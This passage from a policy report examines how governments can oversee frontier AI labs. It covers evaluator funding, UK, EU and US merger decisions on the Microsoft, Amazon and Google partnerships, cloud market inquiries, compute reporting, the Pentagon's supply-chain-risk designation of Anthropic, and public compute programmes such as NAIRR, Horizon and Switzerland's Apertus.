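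Company money can compromise even a careful evaluator. Epoch AI, whose estimates of compute are among the best available, developed a mathematics test called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. Epoch didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it before then. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and answers. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, but it uses free access and computing credits from them.

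According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it will accept embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within the company. They could see far more than a customer can. Without a law requiring the arrangement, Anthropic could change the terms or end it.

### Does having fewer labs make oversight easier?

A few labs are easier to inspect than many. If thorough inspection requires a permanent team of 20 experts per lab, five labs would require 100 experts. At $200,000 each, they would cost $20 million a year, the same as the budget in the House bill. A hundred labs would require 2,000 experts and $400 million a year. Concentration also made the FTC's study of cloud partnerships easier, since it required documents from only five companies.

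However, the same few companies have most of the evidence and could easily hire the inspectors away. Anthropic could take on a 20-person inspection team at its average cost per employee for about $26 million a year, or what it spends on compute in six hours. If the team's findings were confidential, the public might never learn what the team had been working on.

Having few labs is therefore an advantage only if a government can compel them to cooperate. The FTC could demand internal documents, while the UK institute and CAISI have to ask for access to models. Legal powers would help the two institutes more than a modest pay rise, because experts can't test a model without access to it, however well they are paid. The European Commission already has such powers and needs more people who know how to use them.

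## Competition law, cloud rules and purchasing as tools of oversight

Competition authorities have some of the legal powers that AI testers lack. They can demand internal documents, block deals and order companies to change their contracts. But they can use these powers only to protect competition, and several of the most important deals in AI have fallen outside merger rules.

### How merger control works

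Merger control lets an authority block a deal, or attach conditions to it, if the deal would substantially reduce competition. The authority must show that the deal counts as a merger before it can judge the effects. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has to establish three things:

- One business has gained enough control over another. The lowest level that counts is "material influence" over the other company's commercial policy. Above it are de facto control, which means the ability to decide that policy, and outright legal control.
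- The target's UK revenue is above a threshold, or the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.
- No more than four months have passed since the deal took effect or its main facts became known, whichever is later.

EU merger rules apply only when a buyer gains "decisive influence" over a company, and normally only when two of the companies involved each have at least €250 million in EU revenue. A young lab with few sales falls below that revenue threshold, however highly investors value it. US law prohibits any share purchase that may substantially reduce competition, but companies have to notify the government only of certain large deals. Purchases of non-voting shares don't require notice, and non-exclusive licences and job offers generally don't either. An ordinary cloud contract isn't a purchase of a company.

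### What the UK decided

The CMA examined several AI deals, including the four below. It cleared one and found that the other three were outside its powers, each for a different reason.

| Deal | Decision | Enough control? | Large enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Cleared, because Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | No | Outside the CMA's powers |
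| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Not fully decided | Outside the CMA's powers |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No increase since 2019 | Not decided | Outside the CMA's powers |

According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), officials saw no reason to investigate Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI at the time, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. The CMA later concluded that the investment had given Microsoft material influence, and Microsoft agreed, but by then the deadline for a review had passed.

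In December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back, the CMA opened a case to find out whether Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had grown into control. Internal documents showed that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and that it helped Altman return but didn't direct events. OpenAI had also found new investors and made a deal with Apple. But the CMA found that Microsoft could use its supply of compute to put significant pressure on OpenAI. In 2023, OpenAI also consulted Microsoft about working with one of Microsoft's software competitors, and the collaboration didn't go ahead.

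During the case, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft couldn't even materially influence it, but later described Microsoft's potential levers over five critical inputs. The CMA redacted those inputs from its published decision.

Six weeks before the decision, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, and the CMA cited this as a reason for finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The investigation may have encouraged the change, although OpenAI's need for more compute would also explain it. The CMA concluded that it had no power to review the partnership, and stressed that this did not clear the partnership of harming competition.

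Amazon's partnership with Anthropic escaped UK merger control because Anthropic was too small. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Anthropic's UK revenue was below the £70 million threshold and that the two companies' combined share of supply didn't reach 25% on any measure the CMA tried. The CMA therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon could consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues and had the right to hear first about any potential change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* mentions the right to hear first, but the full decision doesn't show it.

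Anthropic is probably no longer too small for the CMA to review its deals. The threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, which is about 3% of Anthropic's estimated revenue for that year. But a larger Amazon stake might still escape review. If Amazon already had material influence in 2024, the CMA could review a new deal only if it gave Amazon a higher level of control.

In the third case, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, other investors had similar rights to consult Anthropic, and Anthropic bought compute from more than one supplier. A side letter first signed in October 2022 set out Google's consultation rights, but the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon.

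Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) reasoned that the team's know-how was the core of the business, and that the licence helped the team continue its work inside Microsoft. It added that hiring a team could be enough even without other assets. The CMA included ChatGPT in Microsoft's market share because Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI in 2019. That investment was too old to review, but including ChatGPT helped give the CMA jurisdiction over the Inflection deal.

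### Action in the EU and the United States

Germany's competition authority also considered the Inflection deal a merger, but it couldn't intervene because Inflection did too little business in Germany. Seven EU countries asked the European Commission to take the case. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves.

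In the United States, the Justice Department came closest to breaking up one of these partnerships. After winning a case over Google's search monopoly, it asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected, and in March 2025 the department asked instead for advance notice of future investments. That September, the judge banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's Gemini app but did not require Google to sell its stake in Anthropic.

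The FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses in late 2024 and was still questioning Microsoft's competitors in early 2026.

### Did the partnerships increase competition?

Amazon told The Independent (*Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*) that its investment in Anthropic was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI". CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, made a similar case to the CMA. It noted that the CMA had itself counted more than 300 developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products rely. It also saw no sign that Anthropic would otherwise have competed with Amazon in cloud computing.

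The history of the field supports part of this argument. In 2019 Google had the researchers, chips and advertising profits to dominate AI, and few investors other than Microsoft would have given OpenAI $1 billion. Anthropic might not have reached the leading group without Amazon's and Google's money and machines. The count of 300 developers is much weaker evidence, because almost none of them could train a frontier model.

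The argument also supports the funding better than the conditions attached to it. A cloud provider can help a new competitor enter the market and still restrict what it does there, as OpenAI's abandoned collaboration suggests. By 2026, many other investors were willing to fund the leading labs, so it was harder to argue that the labs needed to accept such restrictions.

### Which remedy fits which problem

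An authority can impose remedies as conditions on a merger, at the end of a case about anti-competitive conduct, or through rules for especially powerful companies.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive contracts | A lab can't buy compute or sell its models elsewhere | A large minimum-spend commitment can have a similar effect |
| Easier switching | Moving data and software costs too much | Engineers still have to adapt code to different chips |
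| Separation of information | A provider's own AI team learns a customer's plans | Outsiders can't easily check that staff obey the rule |
| Limits on stakes | An owner discourages a lab from competing with it | The lab may lose funding, and a supplier can have influence without shares |
| Access on equal terms | A provider favours its own models or partners when chips are scarce | A regulator has to judge which terms are equal |

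Separating information would most directly address the FTC's findings on providers' access to their partners' secrets. Equal access would help small developers and universities most, but it could discourage the long contracts that data centre owners use to raise money.

All five remedies are meant to make markets work better, which doesn't necessarily make AI safer. If they succeeded, more labs might reach the frontier, and governments would have more companies to inspect. Stronger competition could also push labs to release models sooner.

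### The UK and EU inquiries into cloud computing

Regulators can use cloud rules to impose some of these remedies without a merger. In July 2025, after a 21-month investigation, the CMA's inquiry group found that Microsoft and Amazon together took as much as 70% of UK cloud spending, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. The group criticised barriers to switching and said Microsoft's software licences made Amazon and Google less competitive.

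The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* records the group's recommendation that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status". That status would allow binding rules on how they price and license their services and connect them with other companies' services. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reports that the group thought AI had only a limited influence on cloud competition so far but expected it to matter more.

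The CMA's board chose a milder course in March 2026, accepting non-binding commitments from both companies on exit fees and compatibility and announcing an investigation only of Microsoft's business software (Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation*). The law firm Steptoe, in *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, sees this as consistent with the CMA's recent preference for negotiated outcomes, and notes that the cloud market has several large suppliers rather than a single monopolist. Macfarlanes, another law firm, asks in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* whether the CMA is making too little use of its new powers.

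The critics' case looked stronger by October, when the CMA said that AWS and Microsoft could both do more to remove barriers, and that it might still open a full cloud investigation (Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026)). On the same day, according to Salvador's *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (2026), it proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, which more than a million British businesses and public bodies use. The CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision* (2026)).

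The European Commission opened three cloud investigations in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms. It opened two to assess whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face those rules even though they don't meet the usual size tests, and aimed to finish both in about a year. It opened the third to assess whether the rules suit cloud computing.

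Another EU law, the Data Act, has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 2025, with no more than two months' notice. From January 2027 it will also ban switching charges, including fees for moving data out. Providers can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. These rules could greatly help an ordinary business, but an exit fee matters little to a lab that has promised one provider at least $110 billion.

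### Cloud providers as a point of control

Some researchers want governments to use cloud providers to oversee AI directly. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or ideas. Large clusters are hard to hide, officials can count the chips, and owners can refuse access to them. Few companies make advanced chips, so new supply also has few sources.

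A provider could check who its customers are, report very large training runs and suspend a customer that broke the law. It already records much of what it would need in order to send bills. From those records it can work out the most computation a customer could have done:

- maximum operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × each chip's peak operations per second

If a lab rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days, the chips can perform at most 20,000 × 2,160 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) operations per second, or about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If they do useful work at 40% of peak speed, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵. The provider would know that the lab could have passed the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws, but not whether it had. Billing records also would not show whether the lab had trained one model, trained ten, or answered customers' questions.

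Providers can cut customers off. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israel was using Microsoft's cloud to store data from its surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and hadn't looked at the customer's content. It might not have acted without the newspaper's investigation, so the case illustrates how little a provider may know about what its customers do.

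### The American plan to identify customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed one in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind American cloud accounts, and Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI added the reports on training. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the training reports lost their legal basis, but the identity checks could still go ahead under Trump's 2021 order. The department doesn't appear to have finalised either part.

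Even the full proposal would have given the government little information about frontier labs, because it covered only foreign customers. OpenAI and Anthropic could have kept training models in American data centres without their providers reporting it.

Export controls have filled a small part of the gap. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew a customer would train models for certain Chinese military or weapons uses. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use remotely. Both measures concern foreign adversaries, not the safety of American models.

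### Why the providers make imperfect inspectors

Cloud providers that hold stakes in AI labs have a financial reason not to enforce safety rules against them. Amazon's convertible loans to Anthropic alone were worth $152.8 billion at the offering price. If suspending service to Anthropic cut its share price by 10%, Amazon would lose about $15 billion on those loans, as well as sales to one of its largest customers. A provider that competes with a lab may instead be tempted to use a safety rule as an excuse to delay the lab or learn its plans.

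Many of the most powerful AI computers have no outside provider that could monitor their use. Google DeepMind trains its models in Google's data centres, Meta uses its own, and SpaceXAI belongs to a company that itself rents out compute. A reporting duty on cloud providers would affect OpenAI and Anthropic but miss these competitors, unless it also covered companies that use their own chips. A lab can also split its work among several providers, so that none of them can calculate how much compute it uses in total.

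Customers have good reasons to object to closer monitoring. Hospitals, banks and governments keep confidential data in the same clouds, and labs don't want a competitor to examine their training methods. A law could limit reports to identities, chip numbers and dates, which would protect content but leave officials unable to tell whether a large job was dangerous.

Compute thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. It would fall below the American states' threshold almost at once, and below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ within three years.

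That is a serious problem for a law meant to catch every model that can, for example, help make a weapon. It matters less for a law aimed at the leading labs, because they tend to use better methods to train stronger models rather than to save money. The EU has partly allowed for the problem by letting the Commission change the threshold and apply the stricter rules to a model below it that has a comparable effect.

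### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also set conditions as customers. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless the lab allowed independent tests, reported incidents and kept records of how the model behaved. This needs no new law, and a lab that meets the conditions for one agency may find it easier to do the same for all its customers.

The small size of government contracts limits this leverage. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At its full value, Anthropic's contract would equal just over 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, so they evidently valued the government as a customer for reasons other than immediate income. Government purchasing can also strengthen the largest suppliers.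 According to Tech Policy Press, small British cloud companies complain that public contracts put them at a disadvantage.

The Pentagon put much more pressure on Anthropic in their dispute than the loss of a contract would have. When Anthropic insisted on limits for autonomous weapons and surveillance, the government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. The label can also reduce sales to other companies, because defence contractors may have to stop using a designated supplier's products in their government work.

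The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

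The majority's reasoning could undermine safety. A lab needs to be able to influence its models to correct dangerous behaviour or stop misuse, and a regulator might well require it to keep that ability. The Pentagon had reason to worry that a private company might restrict a military system during an operation. But if merely having that ability counts against a supplier, labs that want government contracts have a reason to give it up.

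### Leverage without accountability

The Pentagon and a cloud provider can both put heavy pressure on a lab, but neither has the job of protecting the public from unsafe AI. The Pentagon used its pressure to remove limits on how it could use a model. A different administration might use the same contracts to demand stricter limits. Either way, officials could set the terms without a vote in Congress or a published safety test.

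Anthropic could at least challenge the government in court. If a cloud provider suspended a lab, the lab could sue over its contract, but members of the public who wanted the provider to act, or to stop, would usually have no case. Marciniak calls this kind of power "private governance" and considers it most dangerous when a service is important and hard to replace, its owner makes decisions in secret, and the people affected can't get those decisions reviewed. While chips are scarce, frontier compute is both important and hard to replace, and confidential contracts often keep providers' decisions secret.

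Marciniak concludes that competition policy is necessary but not enough, and also wants public technical expertise and enforceable rights of review. For cloud providers, that would mean a law stating what they must report, which public body receives it, when they may suspend a customer and who hears an appeal. The public body would also need its own experts, since it could use a provider's report of 20,000 chips in use to decide what to investigate, but not to determine whether the model is safe.

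## Public computing and public research as an alternative

A public body that wants to judge AI models for itself needs computers as well as experts, and most experts outside companies have little computing power. In the April 2024 survey mentioned earlier, a typical academic AI researcher had about four GPUs, and 85% had no cloud budget. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), the Brown University paper that presented the survey, also reports that researchers could usually keep those GPUs for only days at a time, and that only 10% could use H100s.

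The survey covered just 50 people at 35 institutions, and about 60% of them were PhD students. Khandelwal and colleagues found them by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups, so researchers who were unhappy with their computers may have been more likely to answer. Even with a random sample of 50, the 85% figure would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A lab can also have no cloud budget because it buys its own machines. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, although an owner also has to pay for electricity and staff.

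An earlier survey of language researchers, some of them in companies, gave similar results. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of the 229 respondents had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people had access to 86% of the reported GPUs.

UT Austin has more than 5,000 GPUs and says no other university has as much AI computing power (UT Austin, 2025). More than 20 California campuses shared 1,044 GPUs in March 2026, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026). Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive American universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national machines between 2014 and 2023. A new public machine could therefore mostly help universities that already have good computers, unless its operators reserve time for the others.

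### What a small university lab can do

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long academic hardware takes to train models from scratch. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Four A100s could repeat the training in 41 days with standard settings, or 18 days with more efficient ones. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four chips 170 days. Llama 3.1 405B, which took Meta 31 million chip-hours to train, would take four H100s about 880 years.

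A small lab can still adapt open-weight models, study what happens inside them, test commercial models as a paying customer and work on theory. It usually can't train several large models that differ in only one respect, which is the best way to find out why a method works. Researchers at first credited the success of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that links images with text, largely to its training objective. It took three years for more careful experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

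Some safety research also requires training models from scratch. The nonprofit EleutherAI built its own models to study how to stop AI from giving instructions for bioweapons (Marketplace, 2025). Working with the UK AI Security Institute, it removed dangerous material from some models' training data and compared them with models trained on that material. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. Four A100s would need about ten months to train one of them at the speeds Khandelwal and colleagues measured, while a thousand H100s could do it in less than a day.

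### Public machines in operation and on paper

Governments have responded with public compute, which they fund and allocate for research or other public purposes. Some of the best-known programmes do not have a machine yet.

| Programme | Capacity | Public money | Ownership | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | 1,360 H100-class chips in September 2025, plus older chips and donated cloud time | $35 million over five years for an operations centre; machines funded separately | Mostly universities; companies own the donated part | Running as a pilot since 2024 |
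| Horizon, Texas | 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | Over $400 million | University of Texas | GPUs running since mid-2026 |
| CalCompute, California | None | None | The state's university system, if possible | Planning |
| Empire AI, New York | 96 H100s in its first machine, with Blackwell chips to follow | Most of a fund of more than $400 million | A nonprofit consortium of universities | First machine running since 2024 |
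| EU AI factories | 19 sites, including Germany's JUPITER with about 24,000 chips | About €500 million for JUPITER | EU and national bodies | Some running, others under construction |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to five, with about 100,000 chips each | Part of a planned €20 billion fund | Public and private partners | Announced in 2025 |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 NVIDIA chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge | £225 million for the Bristol machine | Universities, with government funding | Running, with a twentyfold expansion promised by 2030 |

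The American programme connects researchers with machines that already exist. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) explain that applicants write a proposal of up to three pages, at least two reviewers read it, and successful teams normally get up to 12 months of access. They must work in the United States and share their results openly. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The $35 million awarded in September 2026 pays the San Diego and Texas supercomputer centres to run a national website, coordinate suppliers and help users, but it doesn't pay for a new supercomputer.

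NAIRR also relies on the companies whose models researchers might want to examine. Its partners at launch included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to NSF. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, and NVIDIA offered about $30 million in cloud time, software and training (FedTech, 2024). Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, promised a million H100-hours (NSF), enough to run 114 H100 chips for a year. Companies can also stop giving, and by September 2025, NVIDIA's, Amazon's and Google's cloud offers were all "on pause".

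Every supplier, public or private, has a representative on the committee that matches projects with machines. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can hide their proposals from the companies. A researcher who wants to investigate a company's model may therefore have to give up donated computing time to keep the proposal hidden from that company.

NAIRR doesn't yet have a permanent basis in law. A bill to provide one passed its full committee in June 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). When members of Congress reintroduced the bill in 2025, the Computing Research Association objected in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the bill didn't authorise a specific level of funding. Without new funding, the NSF would have to pay for NAIRR with money meant for other research.

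California's SB 53 calls for a "fully owned and hosted" public cloud, CalCompute, but this part of the law takes effect only once the state funds it (Counsel Stack). CalCompute was dropped from the budget in May 2026. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that a volunteer group then formed a consortium with the responsible agency's approval. The consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027, will list the computers California already has and who needs more. In June the state also negotiated a half-price contract for Anthropic's Claude, so its agencies are using a private model while the public cloud is still only planned.

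It also matters who sets the rules for a public machine. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries and irrigation systems, which found that shared resources lasted longer when the people affected could help change the rules. The California law reserves six of 14 planning seats for unions and public-interest groups, but that part of the law isn't yet in force, so the volunteer consortium doesn't have to follow it.

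### One frontier lab against the public machines

A Blackwell GPU does roughly as much AI work as 2.5 H100s, so Horizon's 4,000 equal about 10,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1,743,000 at the end of 2025:

- 1,743,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 174 machines like Horizon

Horizon, NAIRR's 1,360 chips, JUPITER and the Bristol machine together provide about 41,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.3% of OpenAI's total. Even this figure overstates public AI capacity relative to OpenAI's, because OpenAI has since bought more compute and the public machines also serve other sciences. *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), from TACC, the Texas centre that runs Horizon, describes plans to use the machine to simulate galaxies, earthquakes and viruses.

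The gap in spending is similar. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends as much on compute in four days as the US government is investing in Horizon over several years. One year's share of the NAIRR operations award, $7 million, would cover about an hour and a half of Anthropic's compute spending.

Some planned public machines are much larger. A European gigafactory with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would have about 14% of OpenAI's 2025 capacity, and five together would have less than all of it. In October 2025, the US Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs to be built with NVIDIA and Oracle. The largest public projects tend to depend on private partners, which may want a share of the computing time or some influence over how it is used.

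### Switzerland's public model

Switzerland has used public compute to build a language model that outsiders can inspect. Researchers at its two federal institutes of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, developed the model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training it took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of what Llama 3.1 405B needed.

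At the speed and price in the earlier training example, this comes to 4.4 million chip-hours and about $9 million, at most a few per cent of the cost of today's most expensive training runs. The team trained the model on Alps, a public national supercomputer in Lugano. Even this modest model used up to 4,096 of the machine's roughly 10,700 NVIDIA chips at once, more than a third of the total.

Apertus did about as well as other open models of its size on general knowledge. It was strong in many languages but weaker at mathematics and coding. Overall, it was roughly level with good open-weight models from 2024 and well behind the frontier when it came out. Its developers wanted a trustworthy model for companies and public administration that respected data licences and included local languages. Schneier and Sanders point out that the developers weren't trying to match frontier labs.

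Apertus is much more unusual for its openness than for its performance. Anyone can examine its parameters, training code and data, and how the team used them. An outsider can therefore check whether the model saw the answers to a test during training, or trace a bias to particular texts. Meta released the parameters of its Llama models but not their training data. Apertus shows that a public institution can build a useful and inspectable model for a modest sum, but not that the same institution could keep up with the frontier, where the cost is far higher and a model becomes outdated within months.

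### Computing power to train academics

Teaching people to work with large models needs far less compute than competing with the labs. If each of the 12,000 university AI researchers in the American census study got 2,000 H100-hours a year, enough to run four chips for three weeks, they would use 24 million chip-hours in total. About 3,900 H100s running 70% of the time could supply this. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $48 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on compute in half a day.

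Horizon could provide more than twice that amount if it did nothing else. Equal shares wouldn't suit everyone, since a theorist may need no chips and an experiment like EleutherAI's may need thousands at once. But the calculation suggests that a large country could afford to give most academics a decent minimum of computing power.

### Computing power to check private models

Testing a finished model is also fairly cheap. If a model uses 400 billion parameters for each token and testers give it 10,000 tasks of a million tokens each, the tests would require 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰ = 8 × 10²¹ operations. On H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed, this would take about 22,000 chip-hours and cost about $44,000.

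Testers can use public chips to examine open-weight models, build realistic test environments and train stand-ins for models they can't see inside. Public chips don't give them access to private models, because a lab that keeps its parameters secret runs the test on its own machines. The UK AI Security Institute has priority access to the country's public AI machines for its research.

A California state agency proposed in November 2026 that independent researchers use CalCompute to test advanced AI and look for security risks, StateScoop reports. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations would help fund it. Developers would therefore contribute money without choosing the researchers, but the income would depend on how much outside checking they bought.

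### Computing power for a public frontier model

Matching the leading labs would cost far more. If a final training run cost $500 million and made up 9.6% of research compute spending, the share at OpenAI in 2024, research compute would cost about $5.2 billion in total. That is more than half of the NSF's entire annual budget, and it does not include staff or the cost of serving users. The spending would also have to continue every year.

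A public lab could spend less by staying a year or two behind private companies and copying methods that had already worked. The lab would give governments a model they understood and controlled, and some protection if a company cut off service or raised prices. But officials wouldn't learn from it what the newest private models could do, which is what they most need to know to regulate those models.

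Openness also becomes harder to defend as public models improve. A lab cannot withdraw a model's parameters after publishing them, and users can often remove the model's safeguards. A public lab that built a model capable of helping with a serious cyberattack might have to keep it secret, and would then lose much of its advantage over a private lab. The public lab could also become another competitor in the AI race that already worries regulators.

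### Ageing chips, familiar suppliers and departing staff

Public machines become outdated because governments replace them slowly. In September 2025, NAIRR still offered 472 of NVIDIA's V100 chips, a design from 2017. TACC expects Horizon to run AI software about 100 times as fast as Frontera, which entered service in 2019. At the growth rate Pilz and colleagues measured, 2.7-fold a year, the leading private machines would become about 1,000 times as fast in seven years. The comparison is rough, since Frontera was mainly for other kinds of science, but it suggests that a public centre on a seven-year cycle can improve its machines 100-fold and still fall tenfold further behind the leading private ones. Buying some new chips every year or two, as Empire AI is doing, would reduce the problem.

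Much of the money also goes to the companies governments want to depend on less. Horizon, JUPITER, Alps and the Bristol machine all use NVIDIA chips, and Horizon's are in a data centre owned by Sabey, a private company (TACC (2024)). Donated services can also create dependence. NVIDIA donated 1,000 "node-months" of its cloud to NAIRR, and researchers who wrote software for the service would have had a reason to keep using it. NVIDIA valued the donation at $24 million, or about $4 per chip-hour if each node had eight chips.

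Owning a machine still gives a government more control than renting one. A cloud provider can withdraw credits or change its prices, while NVIDIA can't easily take back a chip it has sold. Governments can also buy from other manufacturers. Cambridge's machine uses Intel chips, and NAIRR offers chips from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. These help researchers learn other systems, though software written for NVIDIA chips can be harder to run on them.

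The objection about staff is harder to answer. A student who learns to train large models on a public machine becomes more attractive to a frontier lab, so taxpayers may be paying for the lab's recruitment. But governments need some of the same people as inspectors. Public funding is best justified when it also produces something that stays public, such as open data, published experiments or a trained team with secure jobs.

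### Shared laboratories and better research posts

Several proposals call for countries to pool money, often for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that such a laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. One of those years would cost about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in four months. The EU has started on a much smaller scale with RAISE, a pilot launched in November 2025 with €107 million to connect AI researchers across Europe.

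CERN is only a partial model for a public AI laboratory. No company was building a rival particle accelerator, CERN's main machine stays useful for decades, and its physicists can safely publish nearly everything they find. A public AI laboratory would compete with companies for staff and chips, replace its equipment every few years and have to keep some results secret. A laboratory limited to safety research and testing would avoid some of these problems, because its results would remain useful even if its own models were somewhat behind those of companies.

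Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in 2023 and proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This could end the race between labs, but governments would have to stop everyone else, including one another, from developing such systems, and trust a single institution with enormous power. The United States and China would both have to agree, and most of what they would give up belongs to their companies.

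Better research jobs could help sooner and at much lower cost. Besides the pay changes described earlier, Schneier and Sanders want universities to protect researchers from corporate and political interference. Large AI experiments also need engineers who keep thousands of chips working, and short research grants are a poor way to employ them. Employing 100 permanent engineers at $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, about 5% of the investment in Horizon. They would earn far less than at a frontier lab, but they could publish their work, and a government could ask them for advice.
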